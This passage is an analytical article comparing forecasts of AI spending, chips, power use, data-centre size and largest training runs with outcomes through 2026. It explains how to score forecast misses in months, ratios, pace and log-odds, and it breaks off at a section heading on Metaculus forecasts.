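# Why forecasts of AI investment and compute came true more often than forecasts of AI capability

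## What do scaling forecasts predict, and how is a miss measured?

Developers create chatbots, coding agents and similar AI systems through training, in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts its training data well. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, and since about 2020 developers have improved their systems in large part by using more of it. People make two kinds of forecast about where this will lead. An input forecast predicts what goes into AI: spending, chips, electric power, or the amount of computation behind a model. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, such as reach a test score, finish a task or match human experts by a certain date.

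According to a common view of the years 2020 to 2026, forecasts of investment and compute came true or turned out too low, while forecasts of capability proved unreliable. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, fits that view. It rates investment as the essay's most clearly vindicated prediction, and it treats the prediction that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 as still open. An open prediction is not a miss, however, and the common view may be wrong.

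Many forecasts of when AI will become dangerous or very profitable start with a forecast of compute and convert it into capability. They estimate how many chips a given amount of money will buy, how much training those chips will allow, and what a system trained that much will be able to do. A regulator or a power company that plans around the last step needs to know which of the earlier steps have been reliable. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027 (published in April 2025), wrote in a footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns this last step, how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

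### The chain from money to useful work

The first link is money, usually measured as capital expenditure, which is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The money buys AI chips and the electricity to run them, and engineers then connect chips into a cluster so that they can work on one training job. A company that owns a million chips may not have a million-chip cluster, because some of its chips may be in other cities or running finished models for customers.

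Training compute is the total number of operations a cluster performs, over weeks or months, to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the job achieves and the length of the run. A quicker estimate uses the model's size and the amount of training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the network) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six compute the model's prediction, and four compute how to correct it.

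OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and took roughly 87,000 petaflop-hours to train, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). A petaflop-hour is a million billion operations a second for an hour, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by six times the number of parameters gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

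People count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. Forecasters pay special attention to the largest training run, which is the one that used the most compute to train a single model at a given date. The size of this run is an input, but it depends on a company's decision, because the owner of a huge cluster could train several smaller models on it instead.

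Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a new method reaches a given test score with a third of the compute that the old method needed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. In his essay, Aschenbrenner assumed that more computation would add half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms another half, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year.

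That definition relies on "a given test score", which is a measure of capability. In an August 2026 update to its forecasts, AI Futures Project pointed out that effective compute can't be defined without such a measure, because "the same result" has to be the same result on something. Effective compute therefore connects the two halves of the chain, inputs and capability. Spending, chips, power, cluster size and training compute are inputs. A forecast of effective compute already contains a claim about what the systems can do, so counting it as an input would mean including a prediction that nobody can check with an invoice or an electricity meter.

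Benchmark scores come next in the chain. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. A related measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The chain ends in useful work, such as software that ships or research that goes faster because AI did part of it.

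Revenue belongs with the outcomes rather than the inputs, even though it helps pay for the next round of chips, because customers pay for what the systems do. AI Futures Project models revenue as a result of capability. In its data, the leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a composite index of benchmark scores. Revenue is still a looser measure of capability than a test score. The group notes that it also depends on other things, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that a company devotes to serving customers.

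### Scaling laws and the dates people draw from them

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, across eight orders of magnitude. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Other researchers write the curve as L(C) = L₀ + A·C^(−α), where L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and including this floor changes the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that nearly all studies without a floor find an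 exponent near 0.05, and gives about 0.15 for the part of the loss above a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the law is a local empirical fit and not a theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

The curve is tempting to forecasters because it is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes (exactly straight once the floor is subtracted), and a straight line is easy to extend. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a curve with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began. They also used models with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, although they left out the 15 hardest problems and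 wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Scaling laws contain no dates, so to date a prediction, a forecaster has to assume how fast compute will grow. If the compute used in large training runs doubles every nine months, it grows tenfold in about 30 months, which lowers loss by 11% under Kaplan's exponent. Hardly anyone cares about an 11% lower loss, so the forecaster must also convert loss or compute into something people do care about.

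*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict a model's benchmark score from its compute or release date. The simplest methods predict the score directly. The others first fit a straight line from compute or date to a general rating of ability, then an S-shaped curve from the rating to the score. One of the ratings is an Elo score, as in chess, based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models in all. For the best models of their time, the most accurate method used release date instead of compute and had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting the score directly from compute. The researchers suspect that release date is a good stand-in for both growing compute and better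 algorithms.

### Four ways to score a miss

Scoring a forecast starts with a resolution, which is a decision about the true answer to the forecasting question, made under rules fixed beforehand. Scorers can then measure the miss in several ways, and the measure they choose can change which forecaster looks right.

In a hypothetical case, someone forecasts that spending will reach $100 billion by a certain date, but it reaches $200 billion, having grown fourfold a year. The simplest measure of the miss is the ratio of outcome to forecast, which is 2. A ratio works well for money and chips, and for some purposes it is the measure that matters. A utility that built half the power stations its region needed is short by half, however fast demand grew. But a ratio of 2 is a small miss for a quantity that grows as fast as spending does in this example, and a very large one for a quantity that hardly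 changes.

The time-shift error, which is the number of months by which a quantity reached its predicted value early or late, accounts for this. Spending that quadruples in a year doubles in six months, so it passed 100 six months before the forecast date. The error in years is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted spending, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, here log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. If spending had grown by only 20% a year, the same ratio of 2 would have meant an error of 3.8 years.

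There is a precedent for this outside AI in the *Discontinuous progress investigation*, in which the research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies leap ahead of their trend. To compare measures as different as ship size and cotton gin output, it measured each leap by how many years early the progress appeared. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the leap is 95 years.

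AI Impacts divides by the past rate of progress, and anyone scoring forecasts must also choose a rate. If the forecaster who predicted 100 had expected spending to double every year, 200 would have been due a year after the forecast date. By that measure the outcome arrived a year early, even though 100 arrived only half a year early. Both figures are correct, but the time-shift error defined above is the half year, because it uses the forecaster's predicted value and the actual growth.

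A pace multiplier is actual speed divided by predicted speed. AI Futures Project uses it to grade AI 2027, where 1x means that events are keeping pace with the scenario, 2x that they are moving twice as fast and 0.5x half as fast. Calculating it also requires the value on the day of the forecast. If spending was predicted to reach 100 by a certain date and reached 200, the pace depends on when the forecast was made. If it was made one year before that date, when spending was 50, the forecaster expected one doubling and got two, a pace of 2x. If it was made two years before, when spending was 12.5, the forecaster expected three doublings and got four, a pace of 1.33x. The ratio of actual to predicted spending and the time shift are the same in both cases. A long-range forecast can therefore have a pace close to 1x and still be off by as many months as a short-range one.

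A pace multiplier depends on the starting value, so it can also change when someone revises an estimate of the past. AI Futures Project later estimated that it had overstated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, and this correction accounts for much of that item's low score. The measure can also be misread. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's forecasters corrected someone who had mistaken a pace figure for a ratio of outcome to forecast. Finally, an average pace can hide the difference between inputs and capabilities. In the group's first grading, progress was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, but the mean was 75% when each prediction counted equally, and 7 of those 15 predictions were about compute.

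A figure for pace may also compare progress with its own history rather than with a forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Its statement that this puts the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 forecast is a time shift.

The last measure is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and the same update contains an example. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month. Unlike the other three measures, this one credits forecasters for admitting uncertainty. If two forecasters both have a middle estimate of 100 and the outcome is 200, their ratios, time shifts and pace multipliers are identical, even if one gave a 30% chance to 200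 or more and the other gave 1%. This measure gives the first forecaster a better score.

Probabilities are also the natural way to score yes-or-no questions. A common rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high". OpenAI did, so the penalty is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. One such result proves little, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Only a long run of questions can show that somebody's probabilities are good. Superforecasters are people who have proven their accuracy over such a run, usually on world events.

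### Test scores and the trouble with percentage points

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so neither the ratio nor the difference between forecast and result measures a miss reliably. A forecast of 60% can never be too low by a factor of two, and a percentage point represents more capability in some parts of the scale than in others. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a comparison of robot-control systems across benchmarks, shows this with a model in which the odds of success equal capability divided by difficulty. In that model, doubling a system's capability raises a score of 10% by about 8 percentage points, a score of 50% by about 17 and a score of 90% by about 5.

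The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, double each time. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns equal improvements into equal steps. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and every doubling of the odds adds about 0.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same idea. It multiplies the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty by a slope specific to the benchmark, then converts the result into a score with an S-shaped function. The log-odds of a score therefore rise in a straight line with capability, and if capability rises steadily over the years, so do the log-odds. The slope depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty, so the yearly gain has to be estimated separately for each benchmark. By the paper's own account, no single number really captures what a model can do, but it uses one for simplicity, and the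 results agree with expert judgement.

In a second invented case, someone forecasts a score of 30% and the outcome is 90%. The log-odds of 30% are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and those of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, so the gap is about 3.0. If scores on this benchmark have been gaining 2 log-odds a year, the forecast was about a year and a half too slow. That is a bad miss, though it sounds less extreme than a gap of 60 percentage points. Measuring it in years also lets us compare it with the half-year miss in the spending example, which was a third as large.

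Measuring a miss in months puts a dollar figure and a test score on one scale more directly than the other three measures do. A pace multiplier can also do this, but only with agreed starting values and forecasts of similar length. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of 1.9 and the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. The two errors can't be compared in those units. Revenue grew 4.8-fold that year and the Cybench score gained about 2.1 log-odds, so at those rates the errors come to roughly five months for revenue and six months for Cybench.

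The conversion is only as accurate as the yearly gain used in it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the same respondents forecast 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. The survey first listed the starting score as 55%, then as 71.7% after OpenAI announced a stronger model. With the lower start, the year's gain was 1.2 log-odds and the forecast was five months too fast. With the higher start, the gain was only 0.5 and the same 7-point miss equals 13 months. Scores near the top are also harder to convert, because some benchmarks contain faulty problems that no model can be expected to solve. If the true ceiling in the invented case were 95% instead of 100%, the error would grow from 1.5 years to 1.8. Time shifts for benchmarks are therefore uncertain by at least several months, and a difference of a month or two between an input forecast and a capability forecast is too small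 to show which was more accurate.

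## Did forecasts of spending, chips and cluster size come true?

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which put numbers and dates on almost every physical part of the AI build-out. Its infrastructure chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, gives figures for every second year up to 2030. He called them back-of-the-envelope calculations, but they are specific enough to score, and 2026, one of the years he covered, is nearly over.

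Most of the figures follow from two growth rates. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, starting from the cluster used to train GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. He estimated that cluster at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, whichever chips provide it. He expected total investment to grow more slowly, roughly doubling every year.

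| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment in the year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion |
| AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | 5–10 million | tens of millions | 100 million |
| AI's power use as a share of US electricity | 1–2% | 5% | 20% |
| Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Power of the largest cluster | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts |

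The electricity row compares AI's electricity use worldwide with US electricity production. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote that some of that use would be in other countries and that he used the US figure only for scale. The 2024 column partly describes what had already happened, because the year was half over when he wrote, so the 2026 column is a better test of his forecasts.

### The forecasts after one year

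In June 2025 an independent audit compared the essay with public data. The auditor derived the essay's implied values for mid-2025 by assuming steady percentage growth between its 2024 and 2026 figures. This gave about $300 billion of investment, 15 to 20 million chips, 3% of US electricity, and a largest cluster of 300,000 chips drawing 0.3 gigawatts.

The audit found the three totals on target, although some of the evidence was weak. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $320 billion of capital expenditure for 2025. Some of that was not for AI, but spending by smaller buyers such as xAI and ByteDance probably made up the difference. The auditor pieced together an estimate of 12 to 16 million chips, and most of that range is below the waypoint. The evidence for power was the weakest, because the figure included 7 to 9 gigawatts of contracts for electricity that suppliers would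 deliver between 2025 and 2027. Those contracts show that companies were buying enough power to reach 3%, but not that they were already using it.

Aschenbrenner also forecast how much of the advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, would go to AI. The waypoint for 2025 was a share in the mid-teens, and the forecast held when measured against the total output he had assumed, about 400,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month. Morgan Stanley expected AI to take 688,000 wafers in 2025, which is 14% of that total over a year. The auditor used a much larger total and calculated a share of 6 to 7%, but still passed the forecast.

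The largest single jobs that the auditor could verify ran on about 100,000 to 150,000 chips, a third to a half of the number forecast. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner expected, that put them 7 to 11 months behind schedule. The auditor blamed the difficulty of connecting, cooling and powering so many chips in one place. A chip shortage could not explain the delay, since Meta had planned to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and seemed to have linked only about 100,000 of them.

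### Investment, chips and electricity in 2026

World AI investment has overshot the forecast of $500 billion for 2026, with estimates 1.5 to 2 times that amount. The baseline in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, which uses projections from March 2026, is $765 billion for the year: $494 billion for computing equipment, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending higher, approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion. In a separate analysis, Goldman Sachs put global AI investment at 0.9% of world GDP, which is also close to $1 trillion.

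Part of this miss comes from the starting figure of $150 billion for 2024, which was probably too low. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly spending on AI chips add up to about $120 billion for that year, and Aschenbrenner reckoned that close to half of data-centre spending goes on things other than chips, so total investment was probably above $200 billion. From that base, growth to $765 billion in 2026 is only slightly faster than he predicted, though it is a good deal faster if the true figure for 2026 is $1 trillion.

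The chipmaker AMD made a more cautious forecast, which missed by a wider margin. It expected a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027. Aschenbrenner cited that forecast and inferred at least $700 billion of total AI spending. By Goldman Sachs's figures, chip sales and total spending passed those amounts a year early, though the bank's category of computing equipment may be wider than AMD's market.

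Aschenbrenner's "tens of millions" of chips is too vague to score, but a smooth curve through his figures for 2024 and 2028 gives about 27 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025 and 5 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 will be about 33 million, or 1.2 times the value on his curve. That difference is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's sales estimates, which the documentation for *AI Chip Sales* puts at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the chip forecast came true as far as anyone can tell.

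Electricity use is harder to estimate. Aschenbrenner put American production at about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 485 gigawatts, so his 5% corresponds to 24 gigawatts. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide by then. At OpenAI's ratio, they would need about 18 gigawatts, or 3.7% of US output. Tech Jacks Solutions, a less direct source, puts AI data-centre power at about 30 gigawatts on the same date, which is already 6% of US output.

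The lower estimate passed 24 gigawatts around the middle of 2026 if the number of running chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, and newer chips needed about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The higher estimate passed it in the autumn of 2025, so the forecast was either about right or up to nine months too slow. Both estimates measure the power the equipment can draw. Actual consumption is lower because the machines don't always run at full power.

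### The largest cluster

Aschenbrenner's schedule called for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents by August 2024. According to Epoch AI's history of the largest AI data centres, Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, reached that size on 2 September 2024. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached the halfway figure of 300,000 in June 2025, also on time by this measure. That was the same month in which the audit found no single job of that size.

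The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not the buildings are networked together. Aschenbrenner wrote about training clusters, so a data centre of the right size is necessary but not sufficient for his forecast to come true. A data centre's size also doesn't show what companies trained there, so their largest training runs have to be scored separately.

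He forecast one million H100-equivalents and one gigawatt for August 2026. In September the largest operating site was Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI has since estimated that a Huawei data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has a little over 1.1 million. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's 824-megawatt site in Abilene, Texas.

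These power figures leave out cooling, which Aschenbrenner included. New Carlisle needed about 910 megawatts for its computers before its latest expansion, and Epoch AI's usual 20% allowance for an Amazon site brings that to 1.1 gigawatts. The site had enough chips to use that much power by March 2026. It therefore reached a gigawatt about five months early counting cooling, or two months late without it. The cost was also in the predicted range of tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Abilene at $31.2 billion.

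These data can't reliably distinguish dates less than a few months apart. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so a factor of 1.4 equals more than three months of growth. The growth rate is better evidence than any single date. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to the 3.2-fold that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

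### Stock analysts were too low three years in a row

Professional investors had strong reasons to forecast the same spending well, but they did worse. Stock analysts publish estimates of each company's capital expenditure, and the average is called the consensus. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the largest cloud companies, but actual growth was more than 50% in both years.

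Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The 20% growth that analysts forecast for each year would have meant $185 billion in 2024 and $289 billion in 2025, so actual spending was 1.3 and 1.4 times the forecasts. The 2024 forecast was easier to justify than the 2025 one, because spending had fallen from $159 billion to $154 billion in 2023 but then grew 56% in 2024.

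The $289 billion figure is a reconstruction, but other reports from the time support it. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can't keep up with cloud demand* quoted an analyst saying that expectations for 2025 had just risen 12% to about $315 billion, which implies they were about $281 billion before. Part of the rise came from Alphabet, which announced plans to spend $75 billion that year when the consensus was $58.7 billion (S&P Global, 2025).

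The first estimates for 2026 were even further off. In the summer of 2025, according to Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza*, Wall Street expected Microsoft to raise its spending by only $7 billion in 2026, and Alphabet by $9 billion. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $30.9 billion in the first three months of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That $14 billion increase in one quarter was twice what analysts had expected for the whole year. Alphabet more than doubled its spending in the same quarter to $35.7 billion, an increase of about $18 billion.

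Analysts repeatedly raised their forecasts of total spending for 2026. Goldman Sachs recorded a rise from $465 billion to $527 billion in the autumn of 2025. A few months later, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reported a consensus of $667 billion, up $127 billion since the start of that earnings season, which implies a forecast of about $540 billion in January. Vanguard's total for 2026 is $777 billion, again 1.4 times what analysts expected at the start of the year. The companies' own plans were closer to Vanguard's total. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) added up five companies' plans in February and got $660 to $690 billion.

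The $777 billion is partly an estimate because the year isn't over, and it may be too high. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, put the first-quarter spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at just over $130 billion. To reach $700 billion, the four have to average $190 billion in each remaining quarter. But even a final total of $700 billion would be 1.3 times the January consensus.

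Analysts also underestimated Nvidia's revenue. Aschenbrenner complained in a footnote that they expected perhaps $120 to $130 billion in 2025, and he predicted more than $200 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of spending on Nvidia's main AI chips total about $155 billion for that year, excluding networking equipment and other products. That already exceeds the analysts' forecast, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia's total revenue passed $200 billion.

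So forecasters could predict this spending badly even with good information and a financial incentive to get it right. Extending the trend would have worked better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with the group's earlier projection.

### Stargate and other announced projects

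Individual projects have been less reliable than the totals. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. At an even pace, they would have spent more than $220 billion by November 2026. Abilene was the only Stargate site with running chips in Epoch AI's data from June 2026, and the equipment operating there in November had cost about $31 billion. Seven other sites, in places such as Michigan, New Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, had no computing capacity when Epoch AI last observed them.

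It is too early to call Stargate a failed forecast. The partners have until January 2029, spending on large construction projects usually starts slowly, and a lot of money goes into sites before any chips run. Abilene has grown from nothing in mid-2025 to about one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI dates the last step of that growth to 1 November 2026, the date its June data had projected, so the entry may partly reflect the schedule rather than a new observation. A large expansion next door will not add to Stargate's total, because Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and only user.

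The site in the United Arab Emirates is behind schedule. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay's predictions, reports a plan for 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 and eventually 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's June data put the first working capacity in December, at least two months later than planned.

Delays and cuts have affected other companies too. Epoch AI projected in June that New Carlisle would reach 820,000 H100-equivalents that month, but it got there in October. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a fifth more than the site had in November. Epoch AI recently cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Meta may be planning to use, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million. Aschenbrenner's essay mentioned a rumour of a one-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait, due around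 2026, but Epoch AI's June list has no site there.

Electricity is a common cause of delay. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that companies are announcing gigawatts faster than the power arrives. Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint, and according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, buyers of large gas turbines now wait up to six years.

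These delays had little effect on the accuracy of his forecast of the largest cluster, because he had not said who would build it. Six sites have been the largest since August 2024, and when one was late, another could take its place. A forecast about a particular site would often have been wrong even though the overall trend held.

### Forecasts and outcomes compared

The table gives each forecast's error in months, calculated from the actual growth rate. The cloud companies' spending grew 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, and the 87% rate is also used for world AI investment. Chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year and the largest site grew 3.3-fold. A forecast "came true" if it was off by three months or less, and "was exceeded" if the forecast level was reached more than three months early. An exceeded forecast is still a miss, because anyone who relied on it would have prepared for too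 little.

| Forecast | Outcome | Ratio of outcome to forecast | Time-shift error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: $500 billion of world AI investment in 2026 | $765 billion to $1 trillion | 1.5–2.0 | 8–13 months early | Was exceeded |
| Aschenbrenner: tens of millions of chips in 2026 (27 million on his curve) | About 33 million | 1.2 | 3 months early | Came true |
| Aschenbrenner: AI power equal to 5% of US electricity in 2026 | 5–9% at mid-year | 1.1–1.8 | 1–9 months early | Came true or was exceeded |
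| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster of 100,000 chips in August 2024 | 80,000 in mid-August, 100,000 in early September | 0.8 | Less than 1 month late | Came true, counting whole sites |
| Aschenbrenner: 300,000 chips in one job in mid-2025 (the audit's waypoint) | About 100,000–150,000 | 0.3–0.5 | 7–11 months late | Fell short |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster of 1 million chips in August 2026 | A little over 1.1 million by the autumn | About 1.1 | Within about 2 months | Came true, counting whole sites |
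| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster of 1 gigawatt in August 2026 | 0.95 gigawatts without cooling, about 1.3 with it | 0.95–1.3 | 2 months late to 5 months early | Came true without cooling, was exceeded with it |
| Analysts at the start of 2024: about $185 billion of cloud companies' capital expenditure | $241 billion | 1.3 | 7 months early | Was exceeded |
| Analysts at the start of 2025: about $289 billion | $416 billion | 1.4 | 8 months early | Was exceeded |
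| Analysts at the start of 2026: about $540 billion | $777 billion, partly estimated | 1.4 | 7 months early | Was exceeded |
| Companies' own plans in February 2026: $660–690 billion | $777 billion, partly estimated | 1.1–1.2 | 2–3 months early | Came true |
| Stargate: $500 billion by January 2029 | About $31 billion of running equipment in November 2026 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Open |

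## Did forecasts of the largest training run come true?

Forecasters did worse on the largest training run than on total spending or chips, and they erred in both directions. The largest known run is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Elon Musk's xAI released the model in July 2025. A famous trend line from 2018, extended to that month, gives a figure nearly 50,000 times higher. Experienced forecasters writing in the winter of 2022–23 expected the largest run to be many times smaller than Grok 4's.

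### OpenAI's trend of 2018

The trend line comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program DeepMind published in October 2017. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³.

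Grok 4 came out 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. Over that period, compute doubled fewer than 12 times, or about once every eight months. On the 2018 trend of one doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 27 times, bringing the record to about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. That trend would have produced a run of Grok 4's size in early 2021, more than four years before Grok 4 came out.

OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to feel confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and thought it could continue for several more years, but it never forecast that the trend would last until 2025. It also gave figures that show why the trend had to end. The largest runs of the time used hardware costing a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. At tenfold growth a year, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, in just over five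 years unless chips got cheaper. Within two months, Carey (2018) questioned how long such growth could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

The "AI and Compute" trend did not continue after 2018. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In early 2019, members of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 70% chance that an AI would be trained using 6 × 10²³ operations by the end of that year (*Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 2019), but nobody trained one.

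Part of the error comes from measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than the language models of its day. Epoch AI found that language models did not catch up with the overall record until mid-2020. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, which has a 90% interval of four to six.

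### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. She used this figure as a starting point for her model of when transformative AI might arrive. It was too high, but superforecasters later made a bigger miss by predicting $35 million, which was too low.

Cotra's figure now looks two to three times too high. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses the same database, finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Cotra's forecast was about ten months too early if the most expensive run of 2025 cost $500 million, and about 17 months too early if it cost $300 million. These estimates include only the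 part of the chips' price that matches the share of their working life used by the run, and buying the whole cluster costs far more.

But Cotra also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to Grok 4. She overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled. In 2022 she raised her estimate of compute per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate $1 billion would buy almost eight times Grok 4's compute, so the revision made the implied training run much less accurate. If Grok 4 cost $500 million, a dollar actually bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is between her two estimates.

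Metaculus members came closer when forecasting cost over a shorter period. For the first year covered by the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, their median forecast was $128 million and the actual cost was $178 million. At the recent growth rate, costs rise by that much in less than five months.

### Metaculus's forecasts for 2025

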